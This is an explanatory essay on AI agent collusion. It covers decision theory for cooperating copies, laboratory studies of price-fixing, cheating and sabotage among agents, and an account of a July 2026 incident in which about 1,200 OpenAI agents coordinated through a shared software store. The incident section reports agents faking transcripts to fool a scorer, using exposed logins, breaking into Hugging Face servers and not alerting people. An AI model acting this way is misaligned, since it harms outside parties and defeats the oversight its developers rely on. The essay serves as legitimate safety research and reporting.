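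More members also make a plot stronger, which the secrecy calculation leaves out. Authoritarian rulers often purge their inner circle, partly because a rebel in a large circle can find more allies. A plot that needs only 50 of the 1,200 agents could also exclude those most likely to reveal it. Drexler's second condition covers this case, since collusion is much easier when it needs only part of the group.

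### Would copies cooperate?

Decision theorists, who study how an agent should choose, have written about cooperation between copies of an agent. Their standard example is the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which a player faces an exact copy of itself. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* (2026) uses a version in which each copy gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If they choose differently, the defector gains 2 points and the cooperator loses 1.

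Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its choice causes. Its choice doesn't cause its copy's, and defecting earns one point more whatever the copy does, so it should defect. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* cites the philosopher David Lewis (1979) for this answer. Under evidential decision theory, the agent treats its choice as evidence about its copy's. The copy will probably make the same choice, so the agent should cooperate and can expect 1 point instead of 0. Under functional decision theory, the agent should also cooperate, because it chooses the result that would be best given that both copies run the same decision procedure.

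Copies of an AI system don't have to care about each other to have reason to cooperate. In *Can you control the past?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself and is indifferent to its copies. If it faces a perfect copy with identical inputs, the two will make the same choice, and Carlsmith thinks each controls, in a real sense, what the other does. Defenders of causal decision theory reply that the agent doesn't control the copy's choice, however closely the two match.

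Real agents are rarely exact copies, which Kundu and colleagues note would require the same model at the same numerical precision, with the same surrounding software and instructions. They therefore study partial similarity. Let b be the probability that one player switches strategy if the other does. Suppose that both players in the game above are defecting and one considers cooperating. If the second player follows, which happens with probability b, the first gains 1 point. If the second keeps defecting, the first loses 1 point. The expected gain is 2b − 1, so switching is worthwhile when b is above one half.

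In theory, cooperation is much less assured in a large group of near-copies than in a pair. Kundu and colleagues prove that when no player can gain by changing strategy, each player's payoff falls short of what the best common strategy would give by at most R(1 − b^(n−1)), where n is the number of players and R is the gap between a player's best and worst payoffs. With two players and b = 0.999, the shortfall is at most 0.1% of R. With 1,200 players and the same b, it could be as much as 70%, and b must reach 0.9999 to bring the limit down to 11%. These limits are worst cases. In the public-goods game they study, where players contribute to a common pot, full cooperation is the only stable outcome whenever b is above one half.

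The theory also applies only to agents that reason this way. In tests by Kundu and colleagues, six of nine language models always defected at a stated similarity of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, while GPT-5.4 mini defected throughout.

### Do copies want the same thing?

Two copies of a model whose aims are worded identically can have a shared goal or competing ones. If both want a certain company to succeed, either copy can satisfy both by bringing that about. But if each wants its own task to receive a passing mark, they want different outcomes, like two candidates for the same job.

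The twin prisoner's dilemma shows the difference. Suppose each copy cares about the total number of points, not who gets them. The total is 2 if both cooperate, 1 if only one does, and 0 if both defect. Cooperating adds a point whatever the other copy does, so even a strict causal reasoner cooperates. Copies that want points only for themselves need evidential or functional reasoning, or some prospect of dealing with each other again, to cooperate.

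Selfish copies also lose their reason to cooperate when their situations differ, because they no longer face the same decision and one's choice reveals little about the other's. An agent that has nearly used up its budget risks little by joining a dangerous experiment, while one that has just started could lose its whole task. The July 2026 agents showed signs of both selfish and shared aims. Some put their own tasks at risk for the "collective", while the agent that backed out of its riskier test had put the possible benefit below 5% and the risk at perhaps more than 20%, according to METR.

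Copies of an agent that shared an aim for the world would have nothing to fight over after a takeover. If each copy instead wanted to be in charge, they would need a way to share control, and any that expected to lose the later struggle would have a reason to warn people before the takeover.

### What training teaches

Whether agents have any of these motives depends on how developers train them. Christiano examined this in *On heterogeneous objectives* with an example in which two agents each have a daily chance to steal a cookie, worth 1 point. Either agent can stop the other's theft, in which case it earns 1 point and the thief loses 2. Each agent gains by stopping the other, so it seems that no cookie should ever go missing.

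But if the agents meet every day, they can both steal without stopping each other, and each gets 1 point a day. An agent that breaks this truce gets 2 points today, one for its own cookie and one for stopping the other's theft, but gets nothing afterwards if the other agent never trusts it again. Keeping the truce earns more overall if the agent values a point tomorrow at more than half a point today. Letting the agents meet only once would remove this motive, but they might still cooperate by making binding promises, reading each other's reasoning or simulating each other. Christiano kept finding such loopholes and was unsure whether the list was complete.

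Christiano was still not convinced that collusion was inevitable. The usual training method, gradient descent, adjusts a model towards whatever would have scored better on the current case. If each decision is scored separately, a version of the model that stops a theft outscores one that lets it pass, and keeping a truce adds nothing to the score. But Christiano's proof covers only problems with a simple mathematical shape, and training large neural networks is not such a problem. He also warned that training could produce a model that was itself a long-term planner. He agreed with Yudkowsky that if several agents have conflicting long-term aims, people should not count on them to do anything except pursue some mixture of those aims.

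Developers have since moved away from the case that reassured him, and now train agents on long tasks, some of which require teamwork. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* (2026) argues that such training is bound to build the skills that collusion needs, and that it is odd to expect AI systems to cooperate with people but not with each other. A monitor that notices an agent's misconduct has to cooperate with either the agent or the person. One reader objected that collusion, unlike teamwork, is secret, and that developers could train models not to keep secrets from people. That training would help against a hidden plot, but less against agents that collude openly when nobody is checking.

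Christiano suggested that designers could also choose how their systems make decisions, and there is some evidence for this. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a Chinese language model, on games against itself. They sampled 16 answers at a time, scored each by its average result against the others, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. If eight answers cooperate and eight defect, a cooperator averages about −0.07 points and a defector about 1.07, so the training favours defection. After training, the model was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. Without this training, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory, which favours cooperation between copies, 100 times out of 100.

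The researchers think it very unlikely that companies will train models on games exactly like these. More ordinary group training might push models less strongly towards causal decision theory, but companies may also do far more of it, and the researchers have no good estimate of the overall effect. A preference for causal decision theory would also prevent only some kinds of collusion. Two causal reasoners could still keep the truce over the cookies, because one agent's restraint today causes the other's restraint tomorrow.

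## What do experiments show about agents acting in groups?

The truce over the cookies was a thought experiment, but researchers have since put real models into games with much the same structure. They have also given groups of agents jobs in which nothing rewards collusion, to see whether the agents collude anyway. These studies differ in whether researchers told the agents to collude, rewarded them for it, or did neither. Agents that collude on instruction show that they can, but only collusion that agents start by themselves reveals much about their inclinations.

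### When colluding pays

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models run rival firms in a simulated market with two products. Each firm chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose (economists call this a Cournot market). The models were told to maximise profit and could see past prices, quantities and market shares, but could not message each other. Firms in such a market can collude by dividing it up, so that each makes mainly one product and faces little competition.

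To detect this, the researchers calculated what each firm would produce if it made its best reply to the other's output. They then graded each run from 0 to 4 by how much more specialised and concentrated the actual output was than that. The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in matched and mixed pairs, with 90 runs in each of three conditions.

| Condition | Average grade | Runs with severe collusion (grade 4) |
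|---|---|---|
| No rule against collusion | 3.1 | 50% |
| Written ban in the firms' instructions | 3.0 | 44.4% |
| Automatic detection, with fines and suspensions | 1.8 | 5.6% |

The written ban made almost no difference overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it (3.60 against 2.93). Penalties worked much better. In theory, they deter a firm when the chance of a penalty times its size at least equals the extra profit from colluding. If dividing the market adds 100 to a firm's profit and the detector catches it half the time, the penalty has to be at least 200. Firms still triggered at least one enforcement action in 81 of the 90 runs with penalties.

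The drop from 50% to 5.6% may overstate the improvement. The detector flagged the same specialisation and concentration that determined the grades, so a firm could improve its grade by avoiding the visible pattern. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds encourage this kind of gaming. The method also depends on an enforcer that the agents can't switch off, and agents attempting a takeover would have a strong reason to try to disable it first.

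Pairing agents from different developers did not help. Without any rule, the mixed pairs averaged 3.2 and the matched pairs 3.0. This is some evidence against variety as a protection, but Drexler's conditions also included opposed roles, whereas here both firms had the same job and incentive.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar result in a game where sellers compete on price. Three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still colluded, matching one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

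Nobody told the agents in either study to collude, but their instructions gave them the profit motive. Their victims were imaginary customers who could not complain, sue or shut the market down. A takeover would not reward each round of cooperation as these markets did, and its victims would fight back. Two findings still apply to takeovers. Models can find a joint strategy without discussing it, and a written rule may not stop them when they gain by breaking it.

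### When nothing rewards it

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents on the same team would collude if they simply had the chance. In one task, each agent acts for a software engineer. The agents discuss how to divide a list of jobs among the team, and then each picks a job. The researchers know the best result for the team in advance, so they can calculate how much any agent gained or lost by its choice.

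In the main test, the researchers opened a private channel between two randomly chosen agents, without hinting that the agents should use it for anything improper. They compared this with the same task without the channel. In a further condition, they told the pair to maximise its own combined reward. They repeated this with 19 models and measured whether the pair did better than its teammates and how collusive another model, GPT-5.4, rated its messages on a scale from 0 to 5.

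| Change from the comparison runs | Private channel only | Private channel and an instruction to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose pair gained an advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose messages scored at least one point higher | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Eleven out of 19 is weak evidence of a tendency to collude, because a fair coin tossed 19 times comes up heads at least 11 times in about a third of attempts. Averaged over all the models, the pair's advantage was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The scores for the messages did change reliably, by about half a point, but on one of the three versions of the scale, a score of 2 still means "mild coordination that could be normal cooperation". In one example from Nakamura and colleagues, an agent tells its partner which job it is taking and suggests that the partner choose another to avoid duplication. In their abstract,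 they report a propensity to collude in most models, which is more than these numbers support.

GPT-4.1 mini may be an exception. In 50 runs per condition, its pairs gained a small but statistically significant advantage from the private channel. The researchers treat this result as exploratory because they chose the model after it had already scored high. Larger models tended to gain less from the channel than smaller ones.

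Even agents instructed to collude often failed. Some pairs planned to favour themselves but then chose jobs that didn't benefit them, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". In a simulated hospital, pairs reached their goals more reliably if one member controlled the shared supplies, while pairs from ordinary departments had too few options to do much. A few agents in important positions may therefore be more dangerous than many in minor ones. Auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared records both reduced collusion significantly.

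The audit provides little evidence about long plots, because each agent makes its choices within one short exercise and its actions have no delayed consequences. It also doesn't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra communication channel. No agent stood to gain from resisting people, so the weak results are only mildly reassuring about situations where agents would gain from it.

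Other tests build the wrongdoing into the scenario. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, covers 18 models and tests collusion through fraud, in which several agents work together to trick targets out of money or information. Newer models tended to have lower safety scores on collusion. The laboratory assigned risk levels in its other tests but not for collusion, because it thinks the danger depends on more than a model's abilities. A fraud exercise is better evidence of how well agents can cooperate in a crime than of whether they would start one. The newest models tested date from mid-2025.

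Emergence AI, a company that develops AI for businesses, has run simulations that give agents more freedom. *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026) reports that in eight simulations of how leading models handle cybersecurity threats, agents could easily team up to get around restrictions. Eight simulations can show that this happens, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use. The company had earlier simulated five societies, each run by a different model. Grok's society committed 180 crimes and died out within four days, while Claude's was the safest, according to *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026). With one society per model, some of that difference could be luck.

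In most of these experiments, colluders also do not have to find each other. *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026) found that agents assigned a hidden role could sometimes recognise one another in a public conversation, often without monitors noticing.

### Do groups behave worse than their members?

A group could be less safe than its members even if none of them intends to collude. Anderson reports that Shen and colleagues compared organisations of AI agents with the same underlying model working alone, and found that the organisations often behaved more unethically. The comparison is useful because only the grouping changes. It does not show that the agents conspired, since an organisation might also behave worse because each agent sees only part of the job or assumes that another has checked whether the whole is acceptable.

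Anthropic measured a more innocent failure, in which groups do not use everything their members know. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were split among the agents, each known to only one. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, while groups running on the other models did so in only 17 to 36%. Agents either did not mention what they alone knew or did not press it once the others seemed to agree.

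The agents in these groups weren't misbehaving, but the result matters for oversight. If a company set up a panel of agents to watch for misconduct, and the panel behaved like most of Anthropic's groups, it could outvote an agent that correctly noticed something the rest had missed.

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that a related problem can affect human control. It builds on a 2017 result by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues about a single agent that is unsure whether an action would help or harm people. The agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval, or shut itself off. If it trusts the person's judgement, it does best to wait, because the person will approve a good action and stop a bad one. An agent that prefers to wait is called corrigible, meaning it accepts correction.

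To show how this can break down, Agrawal and colleagues imagine two countries whose AI systems both detect a threat to undersea cables. Each system can respond at once or ask its own government first. The table gives the first system's payoffs, and the second system's are symmetric.

| First system's choice | Second system acts | Second system waits | Second system is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 3 | 4 | 4 |
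| Wait for approval | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Shut off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the second system is off, the first gets 5 by waiting for approval and 4 by acting without it, so on its own it is corrigible. If both wait, each gets 6 and neither has a reason to change. But if the second acts, the first gets 3 by acting and only 2 by waiting. Both systems can therefore end up acting, although each then gets 3 instead of 6. The first system should act whenever it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that the second will.

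Agents that are corrigible alone remain corrigible in a group of any size if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. If the actions interact, this guarantee can fail. In the mathematical model, people sometimes approve or reject the wrong thing, so an agent that is confident enough in its action won't wait for them. Under one set of assumptions, it stops waiting once it expects the action to be worth more than 0.5. An agent that expects 0.4 will wait. But if its action is worth an extra 0.15 when another agent also acts, it expects 0.55 in that case and no longer prefers to wait.

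Oversight fails here without collusion, though skipping approval once is far from a takeover. The two cable-defence systems skip approval because neither can rely on the other to wait. Cutting the links between them would therefore not solve the problem, but giving them a reliable way to commit to waiting might. The proof shows that testing agents one at a time can't guarantee that people will be able to correct them as a group, but it doesn't show how often real jobs have payoffs like these.

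### How misbehaviour spreads

One bad agent matters more if others copy it. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematics problems. Their instructions forbade cheating, but some agents learned to cheat anyway, and cheating then suddenly spread to others. Some agents started trying to counter the cheaters but had no tools to stop them.

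Nobody asked the agents to cheat, though they had a motive because they wanted to solve the problems. It is encouraging that some of the agents objected to the cheating, even though all 100 were copies of one model. The cheating might not have got as far if the objectors had been able to alert a person or block a false proof. The experiment is only limited evidence about takeover, because the agents were trying to get past a check on their proofs and were not opposed to the people running the experiment.

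It can also be hard to tell whether a behavior spread between agents or arose in several of them by coincidence. When Anthropic started 30 agents building a computer game at the same time, 18 of them created a code branch with the same name. As with correlated failures, running each agent alone would help show how much of the cheating passed from one to another.

Nakamura and colleagues tested the spread of false claims more directly by planting liars. In a meeting-scheduling task, several agents running GPT-4.1 mini repeated the same false claim about a colleague, such as that it was away all week. The other agents' belief in the claim rose roughly in proportion to the number of liars, but the schedule was affected less. Having each liar target a different colleague harmed the schedule more but convinced fewer agents. Belief stayed especially low in networks where every agent was at most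 two steps from every other, because honest agents could check the claims with their neighbours. More links between agents can therefore help stop a false claim as well as spread it.

Papadopoulos and colleagues found that the spread of misaligned ideas is easy to reduce for now. Anderson suggests that this result may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would spread most in a swarm. A researcher has to guess which ideas to introduce, whereas a real swarm may produce thousands and pass on only the most persuasive. Weckbecker and colleagues studied a subtler route, in which one agent influences another through associations that are not apparent in the plain meaning of its text. Anderson thinks this would be much harder to filter or monitor, since a reviewer could read every message and see nothing wrong.

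In all of this work, agents spread a shortcut, a false belief or a bad tendency among themselves. To take control, agents would also have to agree on a plan and keep to it when conditions changed.

### When copies fight each other

Another Anthropic experiment counts against the idea that copies of a model will naturally side with one another. Anthropic gave three instances of the same model access to one shared program and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic observed them for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times for each of several Claude models.

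Instances of every model quickly assumed that the other instances were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage one another. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that kept shutting down their rivals' work, and disguised malicious code as another agent's. Nobody had told them to fight. They did so because their instructions conflicted and each instance put its own task ahead of any loyalty to its copies.

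How the fights ended depended on the model. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out, or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In many truces, the agents realised that they had conflicting orders, apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a person to step in. But Mythos-class models often locked their rivals out before making peace, so the difference was not simply that abler models were gentler.

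Some of the truces are a reason to doubt that rivalry will keep agents in check. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and when it won, the losers gave up the tasks their users had set. This comes close to collusion as defined earlier, because the agents made a deal that nobody had approved and that left two of the three instructions undone. It was a mild case, and the users may well have preferred an end to the destructive fight. But a larger conspiracy would also need agents that are willing to drop their own tasks to keep an agreement with other agents.

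Copies can also fail to cooperate when all of them would benefit. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents that could talk to one another played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Their near-identical reasoning led them to behave alike, but they did not reach the better outcome that evidential or functional decision theory would recommend.

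The fights over the shared program do not settle Yudkowsky's argument, because the agents had no common opponent. A person could have ended each dispute by choosing a language, and the agents had no reason to fear that person. Researchers could test the argument more directly by giving several agents conflicting tasks, telling them that someone was about to shut them all down, and comparing their behaviour with that of agents facing no shutdown. If the threatened agents stopped fighting and worked together to prevent the shutdown, that would be much stronger evidence of a shared interest against people than price-fixing or a private chat about who does which job.

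## What did 1,200 OpenAI agents do when they found one another?

In laboratory experiments, researchers choose how many agents a group has and what they can do. In July 2026 OpenAI accidentally assembled a far larger group. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident and METR published an independent investigation. Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR investigated with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Their account is the main source on why the agents acted as they did, because it quotes from the agents' chains of thought, the notes a model writes while working out what to do. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on OpenAI's report, complains that the report contains essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models.

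### The test and its broken tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives the agent a program with a known flaw, which it must use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke in. The instructions said an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way.

On many tasks this is impossible, because exploiting the flaw cannot lead to the flag. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). The test's creators think 30 to 40% are impossible, so either their estimate is too high or models have received credit on at least 70 impossible tasks in some other way.

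The broken tasks strongly affected what followed. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, 93% came from the 198 that no model had solved, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they could work. It had given some of them far more room for reasoning than its products allow.

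OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart. Each ran in its own sandbox, a closed-off computer environment without direct access to the internet. But the agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let the sandboxes fetch it from one internal store, a program called Artifactory. The store did not separate its users, and an agent that looked closely could see traces of what others had fetched. The store linked the agents, as the order database linked the purchasing agents in the earlier example.

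About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, among other things. METR understands that OpenAI did not build it to demonstrate dangerous behaviour or train it to comply with every request.

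OpenAI's coding product includes standing instructions to stay within bounds and an optional second model that reviews risky actions. The agents in the test had neither, and OpenAI had also switched off the hacking filters. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the product's instructions and surrounding software cut the rate of attacks on outside infrastructure by more than 99%. The second model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI checked.

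That left the network barriers and a security tool that monitored for intrusions. The tool had already raised an alarm about an earlier run on 27 June, when on-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI paused the tests in early July to repair the software store, which agents had taken over, and resumed them on 7 July.

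### From a request for help to a shared board

On 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible, because the program threw away the only output the flaw could affect. It had already found that it could create folders in the software store, and it realised that a folder's name could carry a message to the other agents. It used its first message to ask for ideas. One of the agents that posted messages wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!" Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

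The founder took the replies as a sign that many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment. It didn't realise that it had started all this, or that some agents had already been using a different board in the same store for about five hours.

OpenAI found precedents for this in its training records. Some agents had left notes in shared storage, often as reminders to themselves. Others found the notes, inferred that they weren't alone and began to trade answers, which training sometimes rewarded. OpenAI believes the habit came from teaching models to use an official teamwork tool, where conferring with other agents helps. In one training run, the frequency of unauthorised messages stayed about the same, but more serious ones, such as those passing on data that agents weren't supposed to share, became much more common.

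Training had also rewarded agents for breaking out of their assigned tools. One agent had to publish a post with an exact time stamp on a practice social media site that offered no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time directly and received a positive reward. OpenAI calls the July incident an "outlier scenario" that required a rare combination of events. But it also reports that faults and misconfigurations make it hard to ensure that every training problem is solvable as intended, so persistent models will probably keep meeting tasks they can't do honestly.

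Within an hour of the first message, an agent suggested that the flags could be calculated from public information. Another later confirmed this by comparing a calculated flag with a real one. As METR understands it, the agents could then have received full marks by submitting the calculated flags. But because of the paper on ExploitGym, they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for not using the intended flaw.

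OpenAI had not set up any such check, so there was no reader. But most of the group's work over the next four days, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to deceive this supposed reader or learn about it.

The false belief also divided the agents. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen its calculated flag, because they thought the scorer would find the first place where the flag appeared in its transcript. Some warned newcomers not to look at their flags. A poisoned agent expected to fail even if it later found a convincing way to fake a proper solution, so it was a natural candidate for risky experiments.

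### How the agents divided the work

About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the newcomer soon began giving other agents work. "We can coordinate broad coalition, but too many duplicate efforts," it reasoned. No person had put it in charge. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had at some point received work that could be traced back to the newcomer, sometimes through several layers of delegation.

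The coordinator pursued three ways of getting past the imagined scorer. Agents could replace the program they were attacking with an easier version, falsify the records of their own actions, or interfere with the grading itself. METR explains that replacing the program would have helped only agents that weren't poisoned, because a poisoned agent's transcript would still show that it had seen the flag earlier. Falsifying records would have helped poisoned agents only if they could alter old records as well as new ones.

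None of the three had produced a general solution by 13 July. The agents made the most progress with the records. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined, agents had faked the record of actions or results. All the fakes METR found were small tests, such as replacing a harmless piece of text, but a skilful forgery would have been harder to find. Some agents crashed their own machines while trying to fake records.

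The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Of the messages METR could classify by their wording, slightly over half shared information or ideas, about a quarter asked for something, and only around 5% claimed, assigned, approved or halted work. The agents worked out many of their rules as problems arose. When the board became too crowded to read, two agents separately invented personal mailboxes, and the second agent's version caught on. Agents could call a halt by writing HOLD or block a plan by writing VETO. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name on 13 July, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages.

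These rules often failed. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and took their silence as consent. Another told everyone to wait, but somebody overwrote its work anyway. A third used the interval between two waves of machine restarts to predict another wave and persuaded others to hurry their plans, but the restarts did not come when it expected.

METR can't tell how much the organising helped the agents and how much it distracted them. But the group did learn some things that an agent could not have learned alone. Grading began only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped. The agent couldn't watch its own work being graded, but it could leave behind a small program that would report to the board when grading began. One agent had devised this scheme but declined to carry out its riskier form. On 11 July, after several other agents had helped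 to prepare the program, a recruit's version sent back the beginning of the command that ran the scorer.

### Agents that gave up their own task

The program left behind could not help the agent that planted it and might spoil that agent's score, so the coordinator appointed recruiters to look for agents that had little budget left. Testing whether the system would load an easier target was riskier, because an agent had to shut down its existing target and could not restore it if the test failed. One coordinator approved such an experiment on the condition that the volunteer accept "permadeath", and the volunteer, which thought it was poisoned, agreed.

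One volunteer promised to take down its target, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told the volunteer that it had no score left to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. The volunteer wrote that its gut was against throwing away the rest of its budget, and added, "Yet continuity and fairness says go". It appears to have gone ahead. A different agent agreed to try to force its machine to restart and promised to report back, but no report came. Within ten minutes, the others were telling everyone not to repeat the experiment.

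Many of these sacrifices were smaller than they sound. An agent that is sure it will fail loses little by failing early, so even a slight concern for the others could be enough reason to do it. This explanation works less well for one agent that still had a very large budget and worried that it was forfeiting its chance. The others urged it on, and it finally reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It thought it was poisoned too, but it still had plenty of time to look for a remedy.

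Agents also shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks. METR found a few explicit trades, in which one agent offered help in return for help, but these were a very small part of the traffic. It noticed no agents trying to free-ride on the others' work, although the board would have made that easy. Training is one possible reason for this behaviour. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* predicts that models that learn to share large coding jobs will become selfless towards the other agents.

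### The attack on Hugging Face

The founder of the board also seems to have started the search that led to the attack. On 9 July it came across a dataset on Hugging Face with records of another model's attempts at a similar test. Access required the owner's approval, so the founder asked whether anyone had a login. On the morning of 10 July, an agent found working logins that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. By then the agents had ways onto the internet, including a computer they had broken into that was rented by a customer of Modal, a cloud company.

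For most of that day, the agents made little progress. They tried to open accounts and asked for access to private datasets, but Hugging Face rejected some of them as bots. Then, early on 11 July, the agent that had found the logins discovered how to make a Hugging Face server reveal private information. Another agent did the same and published instructions. Until then, about a fifth of the agents on the board had been taking part. METR looked at 533 agents active on the board during this period and found that over 90% quickly joined in.

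That afternoon, an agent ran its own commands on one of Hugging Face's servers. It became one of several coordinators that sorted the other agents into "lanes", each responsible for part of the attack. In under 13 hours, the agents went from controlling a single process to having administrator access in several parts of Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI. They eventually ran commands on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories.

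Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped. All eleven that METR ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack had stopped by early that day. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs, but doesn't know what it was. There is no sign that anyone did this to stop the attack, since OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July. The remaining agents carried on until Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Some noticed that their logins no longer worked, and one reported this to the board.

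OpenAI writes that the group "successfully completed its objectives". The break-in succeeded, but it did not achieve its purpose. By 13 July, METR had found no sign that the agents had discovered a general way past the scorer, and interest in Hugging Face had fallen partly because the agents learned so little about the scorer from the stolen material. The first coordinator had hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the machines that ran the test. It assigned agents to look for a connection and seemed to lose interest when they found none.

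### Why they joined

To find out why the agents joined, METR had AI models read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour for recruitment, from about 8 to 9 a.m. on 11 July. An agent could have more than one reason for joining.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
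| Shared infrastructure or logins | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent or an agreed division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the group or returning a favour | 21 |

When the models had to name one main reason for each agent, they chose information about the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. In its report, OpenAI puts more weight on solutions and describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal answers. METR's interpretation fits the circumstances better, because the agents already knew how to calculate the flags and many were sure that no legitimate solution existed. But METR did not have time to check the classifications closely, and it says the two reasons are often hard to separate. An agent might want another model's records for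 the answer they contain or for clues about grading.

The sample also leaves out the agents that started the attack. The 100 agents in it joined after another agent had shown that Hugging Face could be breached, and by then joining was the obvious thing to do. One newcomer decided that it urgently needed to join the current team, with little further reasoning.

Only 21 of the 100 gave helping others as a reason for joining, so most did not join out of loyalty to the group. They shared an obstacle, and the attack looked like a way for all of them to get around it. The figure is weaker evidence of how loyal the agents were in general, because an agent could join for its own sake and still share whatever it found.

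### What they knew, and whom they told

METR checked between 10 and 30 transcripts for whether the agents understood that they were out of bounds, and often found them acknowledging that they or others were doing something unintended. It found no agent that had concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the job. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then gave its reasons for taking part: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

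A few agents did hold back. One decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but kept using its stolen login. A third found email credentials on the hacked computer and suggested on the board that it write to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. An agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means tricking a person into giving access. That agent used the same name as the one that had found the logins and the first way into Hugging Face. The agents thus had some limits, and they could use the board to uphold one as well as to help each other ignore others.

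METR also searched all roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a person. It found between three and six, but none alerted anyone. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task. Others saw no way to report and did not look for one. A few raised their concerns on the board, treating it as the proper authority. One posted a call for urgent containment there after finding a private key in some logs.

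None of the 1,200 agents made a report. If they decided independently, this suggests that each had less than about a 0.25% chance of reporting. But most were instances of one model, so they may have shared a disposition not to report, in which case the result would be little more informative than if it came from a handful of agents. The agents also had no button for contacting a human, so the result doesn't show what they would have done with one.

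The agents put a great deal of effort into deceiving the imagined scorer and often worked to get past automated security checks. They also failed to report what was happening, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide it from people. In the clearest examples, agents labelled harmful contributions to Hugging Face as something bland, such as a temporary network test. One agent also considered keeping a method off the board because a rush to use it might lead somebody to fix the weakness.

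### How far the evidence can be trusted

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had planned for two. On the first visit they started with about 80 transcripts and received some 200 more, all selected by OpenAI. The company later estimated that these covered only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. The investigators reported the gap and asked for more transcripts, and OpenAI eventually supplied a set that the investigators believe covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. An account published after the first visit would have missed much of what happened, including the faked records.

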